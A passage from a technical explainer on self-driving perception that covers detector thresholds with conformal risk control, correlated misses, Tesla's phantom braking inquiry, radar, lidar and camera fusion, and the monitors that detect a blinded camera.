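Instead of pricing misses, a designer can set a limit on them. Conformal risk control, a statistical method that Angelopoulos and colleagues published in 2024, finds the highest threshold that respects such a limit, and it doesn't require calibrated scores. The designer runs the detector on n labeled images, works out the share of objects it misses in each one at a given threshold, and averages these shares to get R. For a miss budget α, the method picks the highest threshold for which

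(n × R + 1) / (n + 1) ≤ α

The added 1 stands for the next image, in which the detector might miss everything. With 128 images and a budget of 20%, R can be at most 19.4%. With only four images, R would have to be zero.

The method guarantees that the expected share of misses in a new image is within the budget, provided that the new image comes from the same mix as the calibration images. Statisticians call this assumption exchangeability. It fails if the engineer calibrates on all kinds of weather and the car then spends an hour in fog. The guarantee also applies only to the average across images, so a detector could meet a 20% budget by finding every object in four images out of five and none in the fifth.

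Taylor and colleagues applied the method to YOLOv8x, a large version of YOLOv8, without retraining it. They set a limit of 20% on missed objects and began with DAWN, a collection of about 1,000 real traffic photographs in fog, rain, snow and sand. With a single threshold for all four conditions, the detector missed 25.1% of the objects in fog. When they repeated the test with 200 random divisions of the images, misses in fog exceeded the limit in 98% of them. Separate thresholds for each kind of weather brought the misses down to between 18.8% and 19.4%, but produced 1.6 to 6.2 false alarms per image.

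On BDD100K, a threshold set on clear days gave a miss rate of 28% to 36% at night. New thresholds for the night images brought the miss rate back to the 20% limit but produced 43 to 117 false alarms per image.

Those counts overstate the problem on the road, because they cover the whole image and most of the boxes would be nowhere near the car's path. They also include boxes that overlap a real object too loosely. Even so, a planner could do little with a hundred spurious objects per frame. The counts are high partly because 11% to 18% of the objects had no matching box even at a threshold of 0.001. Those objects alone used up most of the miss budget, and a 10% budget would have been impossible with this detector.

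Separate thresholds for each kind of weather were less useful than they first appeared. When the researchers weighted misses and false alarms with λ instead of fixing a miss budget, the total penalty with separate thresholds was within about 3% of the total with a single threshold. Presumably the low-scoring real objects in bad conditions sit among so many false boxes that recovering them is rarely worth the extra false alarms. Weather-specific thresholds also require the car to detect the weather, and the camera-based estimators that the team tried could not reliably identify fog.

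The team has completed its threshold results and its reproduction of SeqCRC, the earlier method they are based on. It has only partly tested the λ rule, which uses a second model. The team has fitted this model and found that including more of the detector's internal output for each box lowers the total penalty by about 3% on BDD100K, compared with a simpler version. It still plans to fully compare the rule with a single threshold for values of λ from 1 to 100, recalibrate the model for fog, and use conformal risk control to choose λ, which would combine a penalty with a limit on misses.

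### Ten chances to see the same trailer

A camera records an object many times as the car approaches, so a detector that misses the object in 20% of frames has many chances to detect it. At 30 frames per second, the camera records ten frames in a third of a second. If misses in different frames were independent, the detector would miss the object in all ten with probability 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million.

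But consecutive frames are nearly identical, so a network gives nearly the same output for each. If the trailer is too faint or too unfamiliar in one frame, it probably is in the next. When the cause lasts through all ten frames, the chance of missing the object in every one stays near 20%.

A test on unrelated single images can't distinguish objects a detector always misses from objects it misses only in some frames. Suppose a detector never finds 15% of objects and misses each of the others at random in 6% of frames. It misses about 20% of objects in any one frame and 15% in all ten of ten frames, so adding more frames would barely help.

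*The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) shows how much a safety calculation can depend on this point. In its example, a car approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h, with a lidar detector that runs ten times a second. The tracker drops an object only after nine misses in a row, and another five frames without braking can make a crash unavoidable. A crash therefore requires at least 14 missed frames out of a maximum of 55. In uncrowded scenes, the detector missed the vehicle ahead in 5.2% of the test frames, which the researchers raised to 6.7% to allow for sampling error. If the misses are independent, the chance of 14 or more is about 1 in 87,000.

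The researchers add that this calculation doesn't apply to unusual vehicles. They expect, but haven't measured, that a detector that misses such a vehicle once will probably miss it in every later frame too. If one stopped vehicle in 1,000 were like that, the overall chance of such repeated misses would be about 1 in 1,000, and the figure for ordinary vehicles would hardly matter.

They also treat errors due to rain as independent from one scan to the next, whereas a surface that reflects laser light poorly causes the same problem every time. A white trailer under a bright sky is more like the poorly reflecting surface. As the car gets closer, the trailer grows in the image and its contrast may improve as the background changes. The detector may eventually find it, but by then the car may be too close to stop.

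A tracker also takes longer to confirm a new object when the detector finds it in only some frames. Suppose the tracker needs three detections in a row, the camera takes 30 frames per second, and the car travels at 30 m/s (67 mph), or 1 m per frame. If the detector finds the object in 95% of frames, independently, the car travels an average of 3 m before the tracker confirms the object. At 50% the average is 14 m, and at 30% it is 51 m, which is most of the car's stopping distance. An object that flickers in and out of the detector's output, as the truck at Delray Beach apparently did, can go unconfirmed for a long time. The 2016 Tesla's requirement that camera and radar agree could only make confirmation harder.

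A tracker can drop an accepted object too early if it assumes that detector errors are independent. *Vehicular Multi-Object Tracking with Persistent Detector Failures* (Motro and Ghosh, 2019) describes a distant car that a lidar detector lost for three time steps. Before the gap, the tracker's estimated probability that the car existed was 0.999, and the detector normally missed 5% of such cars. Treating the three misses as independent lowers the probability to 0.11, while allowing for persistent misses lowers it only to 0.875.

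False alarms also persist, and then the assumption has the opposite effect. In another scene, a bicycle, a signpost and some barrier poles looked enough like a vehicle to produce several detections, each with a score of only about 0.15. In a simplified calculation, Motro and Ghosh found that treating four such detections as separate pieces of evidence would give a 99.8% probability that the vehicle was real. Allowing for persistent false alarms raised their tracker's accuracy score from 81.4 to 86.6 with the best detector they tested. Allowing for persistent misses added only 0.2, perhaps because the tracker already accounted for hidden objects in other ways. The test covered only ten scenes, and detectors have improved since 2019.

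Newer systems still make persistent errors. In one example from Kaul and colleagues, a tracker followed a nonexistent object about 20 to 25 m ahead of the car for 19 seconds. In another, a detector failed to match a real vehicle in the car's own lane for about 16 seconds. These two examples don't show how common such errors are, but they show why it is risky to lower the threshold and rely on confirmation to remove the extra false alarms, since the false alarms that last longest are the ones that pass.

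### Braking for nothing

When a car slows sharply for no visible reason, drivers call it phantom braking. In February 2022, NHTSA opened an inquiry into phantom braking that covered about 695,000 Tesla Model 3 and Model Y cars from model years 2021 and 2022. By then it had received 314 complaints, up from 99 at the end of 2021. According to NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2026), the cars typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds at highway speed, with nothing ahead in the lane. Many of the complaints described sunny weather and shadows on the road.

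By the end of the inquiry, NHTSA had counted 1,182 complaints made directly to it and about 25,900 reports in total, most of them from Tesla, or roughly one report for every 27 cars. It identified no crashes or injuries. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars stayed in their lanes and did not stop completely. Complaints fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry on June 29, 2026, without any action by Tesla, citing a low demonstrated hazard, but noted that this did not rule out a defect.

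The inquiry covered braking by cruise control, Autopilot and Full Self-Driving, Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance system. NHTSA treated automatic emergency braking as a separate function, so the figures do not show how often that function brakes unnecessarily.

The absence of crashes fits a calculation in *MTBF Model for AVs* (Oboril, Buerkle and colleagues, 2022). If a car doing 130 km/h brakes hard for one second because of a false alarm, a severe collision can result only if the next vehicle is less than 20 m, or about half a second, behind. The researchers concluded that on highways, misses matter much more than false alarms. They worked for Intel and Mobileye, which had a commercial interest in the question, and they considered only cars following one another in a lane.

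This suggests making λ large, but not enormous. Harmless patterns are far more common on the road than trailers blocking the lane, so a small risk from each false alarm can add up. Drivers may also switch off a system that keeps braking for shadows, and then it prevents no crashes. *Evaluating Object (mis)Detection from a Safety and Reliability Perspective* (2022) describes a direct conflict between minimizing a driverless car's risk and completing its trip, since a car that reacts to every possible danger keeps interrupting its journey.

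The right value also depends on whether a driver is watching the road. If an attentive driver would catch 99 of every 100 misses, a miss by a Level 2 system does, on average, about a hundredth of the harm it would do in a driverless car. A designer might therefore choose λ = 10 instead of 1,000, which raises the cut from about 0.001 to 0.09. If the driver has stopped paying attention, as at Williston, that cut is too high, and the system may discard a box around an object the car should have stopped for.

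It is hard to know how Tesla reduced its phantom braking. Tesla released software updates in February and March 2022 to address unexpected deceleration, but NHTSA's summary doesn't describe how they worked. Complaint numbers also followed publicity about the problem, so they are a poor measure of how often it happened. The updated software could have been better at telling shadows from obstacles. A higher threshold would also have reduced complaints, but it would have caused more misses, which would not show up in complaints about phantom braking.

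## Adding radar, lidar and infrared to the camera

With a camera alone, lowering the detection threshold to catch faint trailers also makes the system mistake more shadows for objects. Adding a second sensor can reduce both kinds of error, because the two sensors mostly fail under different conditions. Radar and lidar emit their own radio waves or light, so the brightness of the sky behind a trailer hardly affects their readings.

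### Radar

A radar transmits radio waves and analyzes the echoes. The delay gives the distance to an object, and the change in frequency, called the Doppler shift, gives how fast the object is approaching. Most car radars work at about 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 4 mm. An object approaching at 30 m/s (67 mph) shifts that frequency by about 15 kHz, so the radar can measure speed without comparing positions over several frames.

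The sky returns no radar echo, and radar waves pass through a coat of paint, because it is much thinner than their wavelength, and reflect off the metal underneath. A white metal trailer and a black one therefore return practically the same echo in any light. Fog hardly affects radar either, because its droplets are tiny compared with the wavelength.

The trailer's angle is a bigger problem. A flat metal wall reflects radio waves much as a mirror reflects light, so the echo is very strong when the trailer is square to the radar. If the trailer is turned by several degrees, most of the energy reflects away from the radar, which then has to detect the trailer from echoes off its wheels, frame and corners.

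Conventional radar is also poor at measuring height. It can separate two objects only if the angle between them, in radians, exceeds roughly the wavelength divided by the size of the antenna. An antenna 2 cm tall can separate objects about 0.2 radians (11 degrees) apart, which is 20 m of height at a distance of 100 m. A trailer across the road and an overhead sign both fall within that span. An antenna would have to be about 8 cm tall to separate the road surface from a sign 5 m above it at that distance.

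Older systems often ignored stationary objects because radar detects so many harmless ones. When a car is doing 30 m/s, every sign, bridge and guardrail ahead approaches it at about 30 m/s, just as a stopped truck does. Suppose the radar picks up ten harmless objects per kilometer, and one stopped vehicle in the lane every 1,000 km. Only about 1 echo in 10,000 is a reason to brake, so braking on every echo would make sense only if a miss were 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm. Carmakers instead filtered out stationary echoes or, like Tesla in 2016, required the camera to confirm them. The same filter can easily remove a crossing trailer, which looks stationary to a radar.

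Imaging radars have many more antenna elements and measure height much better. AEEmobility's *Mobileye*, a trade-press report, describes one from Mobileye that makes half a million detections per second and can pick out a stationary vehicle under a bridge. With a radar like that, a designer has much less reason to filter out stationary objects.

### Lidar

A lidar sends out short pulses of infrared laser light and times their return. A pulse takes about 0.67 microseconds to reach an object 100 m away and come back. The lidar sweeps the pulses across the scene to build a three-dimensional cloud of points.

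The sky returns no lidar pulses, and white paint returns more light than dark paint, so the white trailer is an easy target. If the beams are 0.2 degrees apart, about 900 of them hit the side of a 53-foot trailer 68 m away, the stopping distance calculated earlier for a car at 74 mph. The points form a wall 16 m long that starts about a meter above the road. A simple program could find that wall without recognizing it as a trailer.

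Dark surfaces are harder for lidar to detect. For an object large enough to fill the beam, the returning light falls with the square of the distance, so maximum range grows with the square root of reflectance. If a lidar can just detect white paint that reflects 80% of its light at 250 m, it can detect a dark surface that reflects 5% only out to about 62 m, which is less than that stopping distance.

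Fog weakens a lidar pulse on the way out and again on the way back. The share of light that survives the round trip is e^(−2βd), where d is the distance to the object and β is the extinction coefficient from the formula for haze. In the earlier example of fog with 200 m visibility, 13% of the light survives when the object is 68 m away, while a camera keeps about 36% of the contrast. The lidar may still do better than the camera, because 13% of a strong return may be enough and the object may have had little contrast to begin with. But droplets close to the lidar also reflect some pulses, and the software can mistake these reflections for an object.

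### Infrared cameras

Two quite different kinds of camera are called infrared. Near-infrared and short-wave infrared cameras record reflected light, as ordinary cameras do, but at longer, invisible wavelengths. The trailer and sky may differ more at those wavelengths, but these cameras can also saturate.

A thermal camera records the heat that objects give off. If the sun has warmed the trailer to 40 °C and the sky behind it radiates as if it were at 10 °C, the trailer gives off about 1.5 times as much heat radiation as the sky. The ratio is (313 / 283)⁴ because heat radiation grows with the fourth power of absolute temperature. The trailer's visible color affects the ratio only through temperature, since white paint absorbs less sunlight and stays cooler.

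A thermal camera can't distinguish an object from its background when both are the same temperature, which often happens around sunrise and sunset. The Delray Beach crash happened 27 minutes before sunrise, when the trailer's walls may have been close to the temperature of the background. A thermal camera also doesn't measure distance, and it can't be mounted behind an ordinary windshield because glass blocks the wavelengths it detects. It is mainly useful for finding people and animals at night.

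### Cost and alignment

Each added sensor costs money. An older fact sheet from Mobileye put the price of radar at a tenth that of lidar, and proposed surrounding the car with radars and fitting only one lidar, facing forward. Lidar has become much cheaper since, but a full set is still a large expense. According to Crypto News Navigator, a minor news site, a Waymo robotaxi in early 2026 had 29 cameras, five lidars and six radars. The next version was to have 13 cameras, four lidars and still six radars.

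The sensors also have to be aligned and synchronized. If a lidar is half a degree out of line with the camera, its points land almost 0.9 m to one side at 100 m. If its measurements are 50 milliseconds older than the image, a car at 30 m/s has moved 1.5 m in between. Either error could put a pedestrian's lidar points outside the pedestrian's box in the image, though neither matters much for an object as large as a trailer.

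### Where to combine the measurements

The racing car described at the start combines finished detections from each sensor, so it can keep going if one sensor fails. But each sensor's software may discard weak evidence before it can be combined with evidence from the other sensors.

A system can miss an object when it discards each sensor's weak detections before combining them. Suppose a detector starts from a sum of −4, and a faint trailer in the camera image adds 2.5. The sum is then −1.5, which gives a confidence score of 0.18, and the system discards the box because the score is below the threshold of 0.25. The radar software gets the same weak result and discards its detection too. If the system had added the evidence from both sensors before applying the threshold, the sum would have been −4 + 2.5 + 2.5 = 1, for a score of 0.73. Simple addition is right only if the two sensors' errors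 are independent, but the combined score would still be above the threshold even if the errors overlapped a good deal.

Combining raw data keeps the most evidence. The software might attach a lidar distance to each pixel before a network detects objects. This requires precise alignment between the sensors, and a fault in one sensor can spoil the input for the whole network. A common compromise is to combine features, the intermediate outputs inside a network. One network processes the image and another processes the lidar points, and both convert their features to a shared overhead map of the road. A third network then uses the map to draw boxes around objects. Training determines how much this last network relies on each sensor. If the training data contain few scenes with a blinded camera, it may learn to rely too much on the camera.

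Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, processes each sensor type separately before combining the data, according to Carscoops (2026). Mobileye keeps camera data separate from radar and lidar data for longer. *True Redundancy* describes Mobileye's two channels, one using only cameras and the other only radar and lidar, each of which builds a complete model of the surroundings. The company built test cars that drive on either channel alone.

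### Acting on either sensor or on both

When two channels disagree about an obstacle, the car needs a rule. Suppose each channel misses 1 in 1,000 real obstacles and reports an obstacle on 1 in 1,000 stretches of clear road, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either channel reports an obstacle, it misses one only when both channels do:

0.001 × 0.001 = 0.000001, or 1 in a million

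But the car now brakes for the false alarms of both channels, about 2 in 1,000. If the car requires both channels to agree, the rates of misses and false alarms swap. Safety engineers write such rules as "M out of N", a notation that *Reliability of fault-tolerant system architectures for automated driving systems* (2022) applies to cameras, radar and lidar. A third channel allows a majority vote, which keeps both misses and false alarms low.

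| Rule | Misses per million obstacles | False alarms per million clear stretches |
|---|---|---|
| One channel | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Either of two | 1 | 1,999 |
| Both of two | 1,999 | 1 |
| Two out of three | 3 | 3 |

BMW's Level 3 system, Personal Pilot, uses a form of majority vote, according to *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025). A main channel combines all the sensors for normal, comfortable driving. The software also computes safety limits from each sensor channel separately, and switches to a safe fallback path if the car violates two or more of these limits. A ghost object in one channel is therefore not enough to cause an emergency stop.

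All these figures assume that the two channels' misses are independent. Suppose instead that 10% of each channel's misses have a cause that affects both channels. Those shared misses happen for 0.1 × 0.001, or 1 in 10,000 obstacles, and the either-channel rule can't prevent any of them. The remaining misses are still independent and coincide for less than one obstacle in a million. The total is about 100.8 misses per million obstacles, roughly a hundred times as many as with full independence. Halving each channel's independent misses would lower the total only to 100.2, so an engineer should look for shared causes first.

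Fog can make a camera and a lidar fail together, and in a vote among camera, lidar and radar, the two failed sensors can then outvote the working radar. Mud or snow can cover several sensors at once, and all of them may depend on one power supply or computer. A less obvious shared cause of failure is the training data. If the people who labeled the camera images and the lidar scans left out overturned trucks in both, both networks may learn to ignore them.

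Running several programs on the same sensors helps only when software causes the missed detection. *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) describes a design in which several AI models each produce a list of objects, a voter compares the lists, and a separate path without AI serves as a fallback. This is a sensible way to protect against a network's blind spots, but it doesn't help when a trailer is missing from the shared sensor measurements.

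An average miss rate can also hide much higher rates in particular scenes. A camera system that misses 1 in 1,000 obstacles overall might miss half of all white trailers under a bright sky. For those trailers, the either-channel rule misses 1 in 2,000, and nearly all of the protection comes from the second sensor, which is still a strong reason to have one.

### Does a second channel multiply safety?

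Mobileye makes the strongest version of the multiplication argument. It says that separating cameras from radar and lidar makes the two channels more independent, so the chance that both miss an object is one channel's miss rate multiplied by the other's. In *The Challenge of Supporting AV at Scale*, Mobileye's chief executive, Amnon Shashua, compares the two channels to carrying an iPhone and an Android phone, which are very unlikely to crash at the same moment. The comparison works for software crashes, but a shared cause such as water damage can disable both phones at once.

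Shashua estimates that human drivers have an accident with injuries about once in 50,000 hours, and argues that a large robotaxi fleet needs a perception system a thousand times better, with one failure in 50 million hours. If two channels fail independently of each other in any given hour, each can fail as often as once in about 7,100 hours (the square root of 50 million) and the pair will still meet that target. But if 10% of each channel's failures are shared, the pair fails about once in 71,000 hours, which is only 1.4 times as good as the human figure. Even if the channels shared just 1 failure in 7,000, they would fail together twice as often as the target allows.

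*On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Mobileye's safety paper, treats full independence as too strong an assumption. It uses a weaker condition, in which the probability that two channels fail together is at most c times the product of their separate probabilities. Full independence means c = 1, and in the example with 10% shared misses, c is about 100. If three channels each fail with probability p, a majority vote fails with probability at most about 3cp².

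The paper also accepts that fog affects both cameras and lidar, but argues that their errors differ, since the camera may miss an object while the lidar reports an object that isn't there. This is partly right, but the two-way loss calculated above means that lidar can also miss a dark object in fog.

The more serious difficulty is measuring c. Mobileye says separate channels reduce testing because each needs only tens of thousands of hours of validation data, compared with hundreds of millions for a system that fuses its sensors early. Separate tests measure how often each channel fails, but engineers can measure how often both fail together only by running both on the same drives, and even then joint failures are too rare to count. If both channels failed together once every 71,000 hours on average, a 30,000-hour test would have about a 65% chance of showing no joint failure.

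So separate channels multiply safety only to the extent that their failures are independent, which testing on this scale can't establish. They are still a good idea, because in the first example they made misses about ten times rarer even with 10% of misses shared, and a car that loses one channel can keep driving on the other. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2024), in *The Mobileye safety methodology for fully autonomous driving*, also make clear that a long average time between failures isn't enough, and that a developer must separately eliminate unreasonable risks. Failing to detect a crossing trailer in a known kind of light would be a good candidate, however rarely it happened.

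### Weighting sensors by their current reliability

Fixed rules for combining sensors give a camera that faces the sun the same weight as one in good light. A better system would adjust each sensor's weight as conditions change.

For a measurement such as distance, the standard method weights each value by 1 divided by the square of its typical error. Suppose the camera puts a trailer at 80 m with a typical error of 8 m, and the radar puts it at 70 m with a typical error of 1 m. The weights are 1/64 and 1, and the combined estimate is

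(80 / 64 + 70) / (1 / 64 + 1) ≈ 70.2 m

The camera hardly changes the result. If fresh snow covers the radar and raises its error to 20 m, the same formula gives most of the weight to the camera.

The system uses a similar calculation to decide whether the trailer exists at all. The sum again starts at −4. If the radar adds 4.5 and the camera, facing a white sky, registers nothing and subtracts 2, the sum is −1.5 and the score is 0.18, so the system drops the trailer. But an empty image is evidence of an empty road only if the camera could have recorded something there. If the software detects that part of the image is saturated and gives the camera a fifth of its normal weight, the camera subtracts only 0.4. The sum is then 0.1 and the score is 0.52, which is enough to keep the trailer.

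*Reliability-Guided Depth Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) reports that with reliability weighting, a robot's success rate under severe glare rose from 28.6% to 91.4%. But the robot was driving indoors, over polished floors and past glass walls, with a single depth camera, which projects an infrared pattern and calculates distance from how the pattern appears. Glare made this camera report obstacles that weren't there, so the robot stopped or took detours. The study is therefore about false alarms from a single sensor, while in the white trailer case one of several sensors may have missed a real obstacle.

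The method itself is simple. A small network gives each pixel's depth measurement a reliability R between 0 and 1. The software ignores measurements with R below 0.3. It uses the others to update the probability p that a spot on the robot's map is blocked:

new p = 0.85 × old p + 0.15 × R × observation

The observation is 1 if the camera reports an obstacle at a spot, and the robot treats that spot as blocked once p exceeds 0.7. An obstacle that the network scores as fully reliable raises p from its initial 0.5 to above 0.7 in four frames, while glare scored at 0.2 never changes the map.

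The figure of 28.6% is for a system with no protection against glare. Simply rejecting depth readings that jump from frame to frame raised success to 68.5%, so only the improvement beyond that is due to the learned weighting. Tsai trained and tested the network on separate recordings from the same three kinds of indoor scene, so the results don't show how well it would work in a new building.

With this formula, p settles at R if the camera keeps reporting an obstacle with the same reliability. If the network always scores a real obstacle at 0.6, p never crosses the 0.7 threshold, and the robot never marks that location as blocked. Tsai acknowledges that the method can leave out real obstacles when most of the view is unreliable, and suggests that the robot then slow down and look again from another position. That is reasonable in a corridor, but on a highway it works only if another sensor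 detects the obstacle or the car slows down early enough.

Tsai lists weighting across cameras, lidar and other sensors as future work. The principle should carry over to cars, because a second type of sensor can supply the evidence that a camera blinded by glare lacks. But the weighting can itself fail if the software rates the blinded camera as reliable. The empty image then counts at full weight as evidence that no trailer is there, as it would without the weighting.

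### Cameras alone, or cameras with radar and lidar

In 2016 Tesla planned to let radar trigger braking by itself. But from May 2021 it delivered Model 3 and Model Y cars in North America without radar, and the Model S and Model X followed in February 2022, according to Motor Authority. Tesla later switched off the radar in cars that customers already had. Its service bulletin *Disable Front Radar Sensor* (2023) covers this change for 2021 and 2022 Model S cars and classifies it as "non-safety-related".

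In an April 2021 post reprinted in Engadget's *Tesla starts phasing out radar sensors in favor of vision-only Autopilot*, Elon Musk argued that radar has to improve the overall signal noticeably to justify the work of integrating it, because cameras deliver several orders of magnitude more bits per second than radar or lidar. That argument is fair for most scenes but applies poorly to the white trailer, because a hundred thousand saturated pixels can contain less information about the trailer than a single radar echo.

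Musk later argued that ambiguity increases risk when sensors conflict. "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" he asked in an August 2025 post quoted by Electrek (2025). He said Tesla had turned off its radars to increase safety.

Sensors do conflict, as Tesla found with radar echoes from overhead signs. Once the cameras got better, a radar with poor vertical resolution may well have caused more trouble than it prevented. But that doesn't justify removing other sensors in general, because a car with only cameras avoids these conflicts at the risk of not detecting when the cameras have failed. Reliability weighting is a workable answer to Musk's question, at least when the system can tell which sensor is unreliable. Musk also claimed that sensor conflict was why Waymo's cars couldn't drive on highways, but Futurism pointed out that Waymo had been testing on highways in Phoenix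 since 2024, with an employee behind the wheel.

Tesla's phantom braking offers a rough check on the conflict argument. If radar had been a major cause of false braking, removing it should have helped fairly soon. Instead, complaints to the US regulator, NHTSA, began to climb in November 2021, a few months after the change. When NHTSA closed its inquiry, it noted that some of the behavior in Tesla's data "aligned with the transition" to cameras alone. The timing is weak evidence, because publicity also drove complaints. Complaints later almost stopped without radar coming back, so a camera-only system can evidently avoid most of the false braking that drivers report. Nobody outside Tesla knows whether it misses more objects as a result.

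Tesla's broadest claim is that cameras already capture enough information to drive. Its head of AI, Ashok Elluswamy, argued in January 2026 that self-driving is an AI problem rather than a sensor problem, since people drive with their eyes. Waymo's chief executive, Dmitri Dolgov, partly agrees. He called human driving a "proof of existence" and said that cameras would be a reasonable choice for matching human performance or for driver assistance. But he said in remarks published in CleanTechnica's *Waymo CEO* (2026) that for a driverless car meant to be far safer than a human driver, weak sensing produces "a safety curve that flattens out way too early".

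People can drive by sight, but they also crash in glare, so their example doesn't show that vision is enough in the hardest scenes. Better AI cannot recover a trailer from pixels that all hold the same value, but it can slow the car, keep track of a truck that was about to cross, or rely on the truck's wheels and shadow. The argument for using only cameras is therefore much stronger for typical driving than for the few scenes in which the camera records nothing useful.

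Waymo's evidence has limits too. Waymo (2026) called multiple sensor types indispensable in an August post, after more than 200 million miles of driving. Those miles alone can't show how well the same software would do with only cameras, because the cars had all three sensor types. TechRadar retells Dolgov's example of a car that drove itself back to its depot after a branch caught in its wipers and covered a camera. The example shows that the other sensors can compensate for a blocked camera, but not how often they prevent a crash.

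The companies that keep radar and lidar also disagree about why. Mobileye wants each channel to be able to replace the other. Slashdot's *Waymo CEO Explains Why Camera-Only Self-Driving Falls Short* reports that Waymo's Dolgov told an interviewer the sensor types are "not backups to each other" and that their combined view is vastly better than any single one. If a car needs all its sensors to get a full picture, no single sensor can do the whole job, so multiplying their miss rates makes no sense. Unlike Waymo's design, Mobileye's case for less testing depends on that multiplication.

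All three companies have a commercial interest. Tesla has sold millions of cars without radar or lidar, and adding them would be expensive. Waymo has invested heavily in its own sensors, and Mobileye sells imaging radar as well as camera systems.

### The document called "Radar Saves Us"

Musk has been less categorical in private. In direct messages to an Electrek journalist, he conceded that "vision with high-resolution radar would be better than pure vision", but said that no such radar existed when Tesla made its choice and that ordinary radar made the signal worse. Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026) recounts the exchange and argues that high-resolution radar has been widely available for years. If so, Musk's argument about availability may hold for 2021 but is much weaker now.

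NHTSA is investigating crashes in glare, fog and dust involving Tesla's Full Self-Driving. In a letter sent on July 2, 2026, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), it asked Tesla for the material behind an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us", including internal messages, technical reports and test records. It also asked Tesla to explain how the document relates to any design changes. Tesla had already handed over the document, which NHTSA wrote appears particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of the limits of a vision-only system. Tesla's answer was due on August 12.

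The document's contents are not public as of early December 2026. Electrek considers it almost certain that the document contains a Tesla analysis showing that radar detects objects that cameras miss. That is a reasonable guess based on the title and NHTSA's interest, but the document could equally cover a few incidents with an old radar, or contain an argument that other Tesla engineers later rebutted.

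Tesla's answers to other parts of the letter may provide better evidence. NHTSA asked for any reduced-visibility tests from before and after the 2021 change, and for the greatest distance at which each sensor can detect and classify objects in clear conditions, fog, smoke and glare. Those figures would show how much range Tesla's cameras lose in glare, and how much of that range radar could have restored, if Tesla kept results from its radar cars. The public may not see them, because Tesla has asked NHTSA to keep parts of at least one other submission in the investigation confidential (*Request for Confidential Treatment*, 2026).

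## Noticing that the camera cannot see, and what the car does next

A car's software must detect that a camera is blinded before it can respond by giving that camera less weight, warning the driver or slowing down. The object detector doesn't reveal this, since it returns the same empty list whether the road is clear or the image is washed out. Carmakers therefore add degradation detection, separate software that checks whether the camera images are still good enough for driving.

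### Measuring the image

The checks that need the least computation don't use a neural network. The software can count saturated pixels, and it can measure blur by doubling each pixel's value and subtracting the values on either side. For a row of pixels with the values 100, 100, 200, 200, this gives −100 and +100 at the edge. If blur spreads the same edge out to 100, 100, 125, 150, 175, 200, 200, the results are −25 and +25, with zeros between them. The sum of their squares falls from 20,000 to 1,250. The software averages these squares over the image and reports blur when the average is too low, although an empty road under a plain sky also scores low because it has few edges.

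An average over the whole image can hide a small but dangerous patch. In a 1,280 by 960 image from the camera in the earlier trailer example, a car 100 m away covers about 25 by 21 pixels, or 0.04% of the image. A patch of glare that fills 1% of the image has more than 20 times the area of that car and could hide it completely. A useful monitor therefore divides the image into blocks and sets stricter limits for the blocks that show the road ahead.

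Mud on the lens stays in the same place in the image while the scene moves, so the software can look for pixels that hardly change over many seconds of driving. Fog removes more contrast at greater distances, and lane markings are handy for measuring this because the same paint appears both near and far. By Koschmieder's law, the difference in brightness between paint and road shrinks by a factor of e^(−βd). Suppose a camera with a linear response records a difference of 40 levels at 10 m and 20 levels at 50 m. Then

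β = ln(40 / 20) / (50 − 10) ≈ 0.017 per meter

and the visibility, 3 / β, is about 173 m. The result is a distance, which the car can use to choose a safe speed. Worn paint farther down the road would give a false reading of fog, though.

### Training a network to find glare

Developers can also train a network on images that people have labeled as clear, foggy, dirty or full of glare. The network can learn distinctions that simple measures miss, such as the difference between a white sky and sunlight scattered across the lens.

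Tesla appears to use this approach. In its July 2026 letter to the company, NHTSA names two monitors, "Legacy Vision Failsafe" and "Vision Failsafe Ranker". It asks how many images each was trained on, how many of those showed fog, glare or dust, and where Tesla set the classification threshold. Both are presumably trained classifiers, though Tesla hasn't published how they work.

As with a detector, raising a monitor's threshold reduces false warnings but means the monitor misses more real glare. If a monitor checks the image once a second and wrongly reports a blinded camera in 1 of every 10,000 checks, the driver gets a false warning about every 2.8 hours. NHTSA asked Tesla to describe the changes it had made since April 2023 to reduce false detections and needless braking in poor visibility, and to report any increase in misses those changes caused.

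### Looking for the effects of a bad image

Other monitors check for signs that perception has stopped working. If the lidar detects a cluster of points in the lane and the camera detects nothing there, at least one of them is wrong. Tesla gave up the comparison with radar when it removed radar from its cars. A car with only cameras can still compare cameras whose views overlap, but a low sun ahead can blind all the forward cameras at once. The car can also compare the image with a map, such as by checking for a traffic light that should be in view.

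A track that suddenly vanishes is another sign that the camera cannot see. A car that the tracker has followed for 20 seconds can't leave the lane in a thirtieth of a second, so if its detections suddenly stop, the camera or the detector has probably failed. Another vehicle may have hidden it, but that rarely happens to several cars at once. If four tracks each have an independent 5% chance of disappearing, all four disappear together only about six times in a million. This method can't find objects that the detector never detected.

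The software can also measure how unfamiliar an image is. A network converts each image into a list of internal numbers, and the developer records the average and the typical spread of each number over the training images. On the road, the software computes

unfamiliarity = sum of ((value − average) / spread)²

With 100 independent numbers, an ordinary image scores about 100, give or take 14. If thick dust shifts every number by twice its usual spread, the score rises to about 500, which is easy to notice. If a single number shifts by four times its usual spread, the score rises only to about 115, well within the normal range. This kind of measure is therefore better at detecting a change in the whole image than a problem in one part of it.

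Whether an image is familiar doesn't reliably indicate whether it is safe. A monitor set to catch nearly every bad frame may also flag most of the good ones, as the lidar monitor by Yatbaz and colleagues did. A driver would soon ignore a warning that came on that often.

### Why a monitor can miss the white trailer

Suppose the trailer matches the sky. The lane markings are sharp, the trees have plenty of texture, and the tracker follows the other cars without trouble. No track disappears, because the detector never found the trailer. A plain pale area above the road is also among the most common sights in the training images. The camera is working well by every measure of image quality, and nothing triggers the monitor's alarm.

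If saturation hid the trailer, the monitor can measure the saturation, but that may not help much. In the earlier example of automatic exposure, the sky filled a third of the image and saturated whether or not a trailer was there. A monitor that warned at that level of saturation would keep warning for much of a sunny afternoon.

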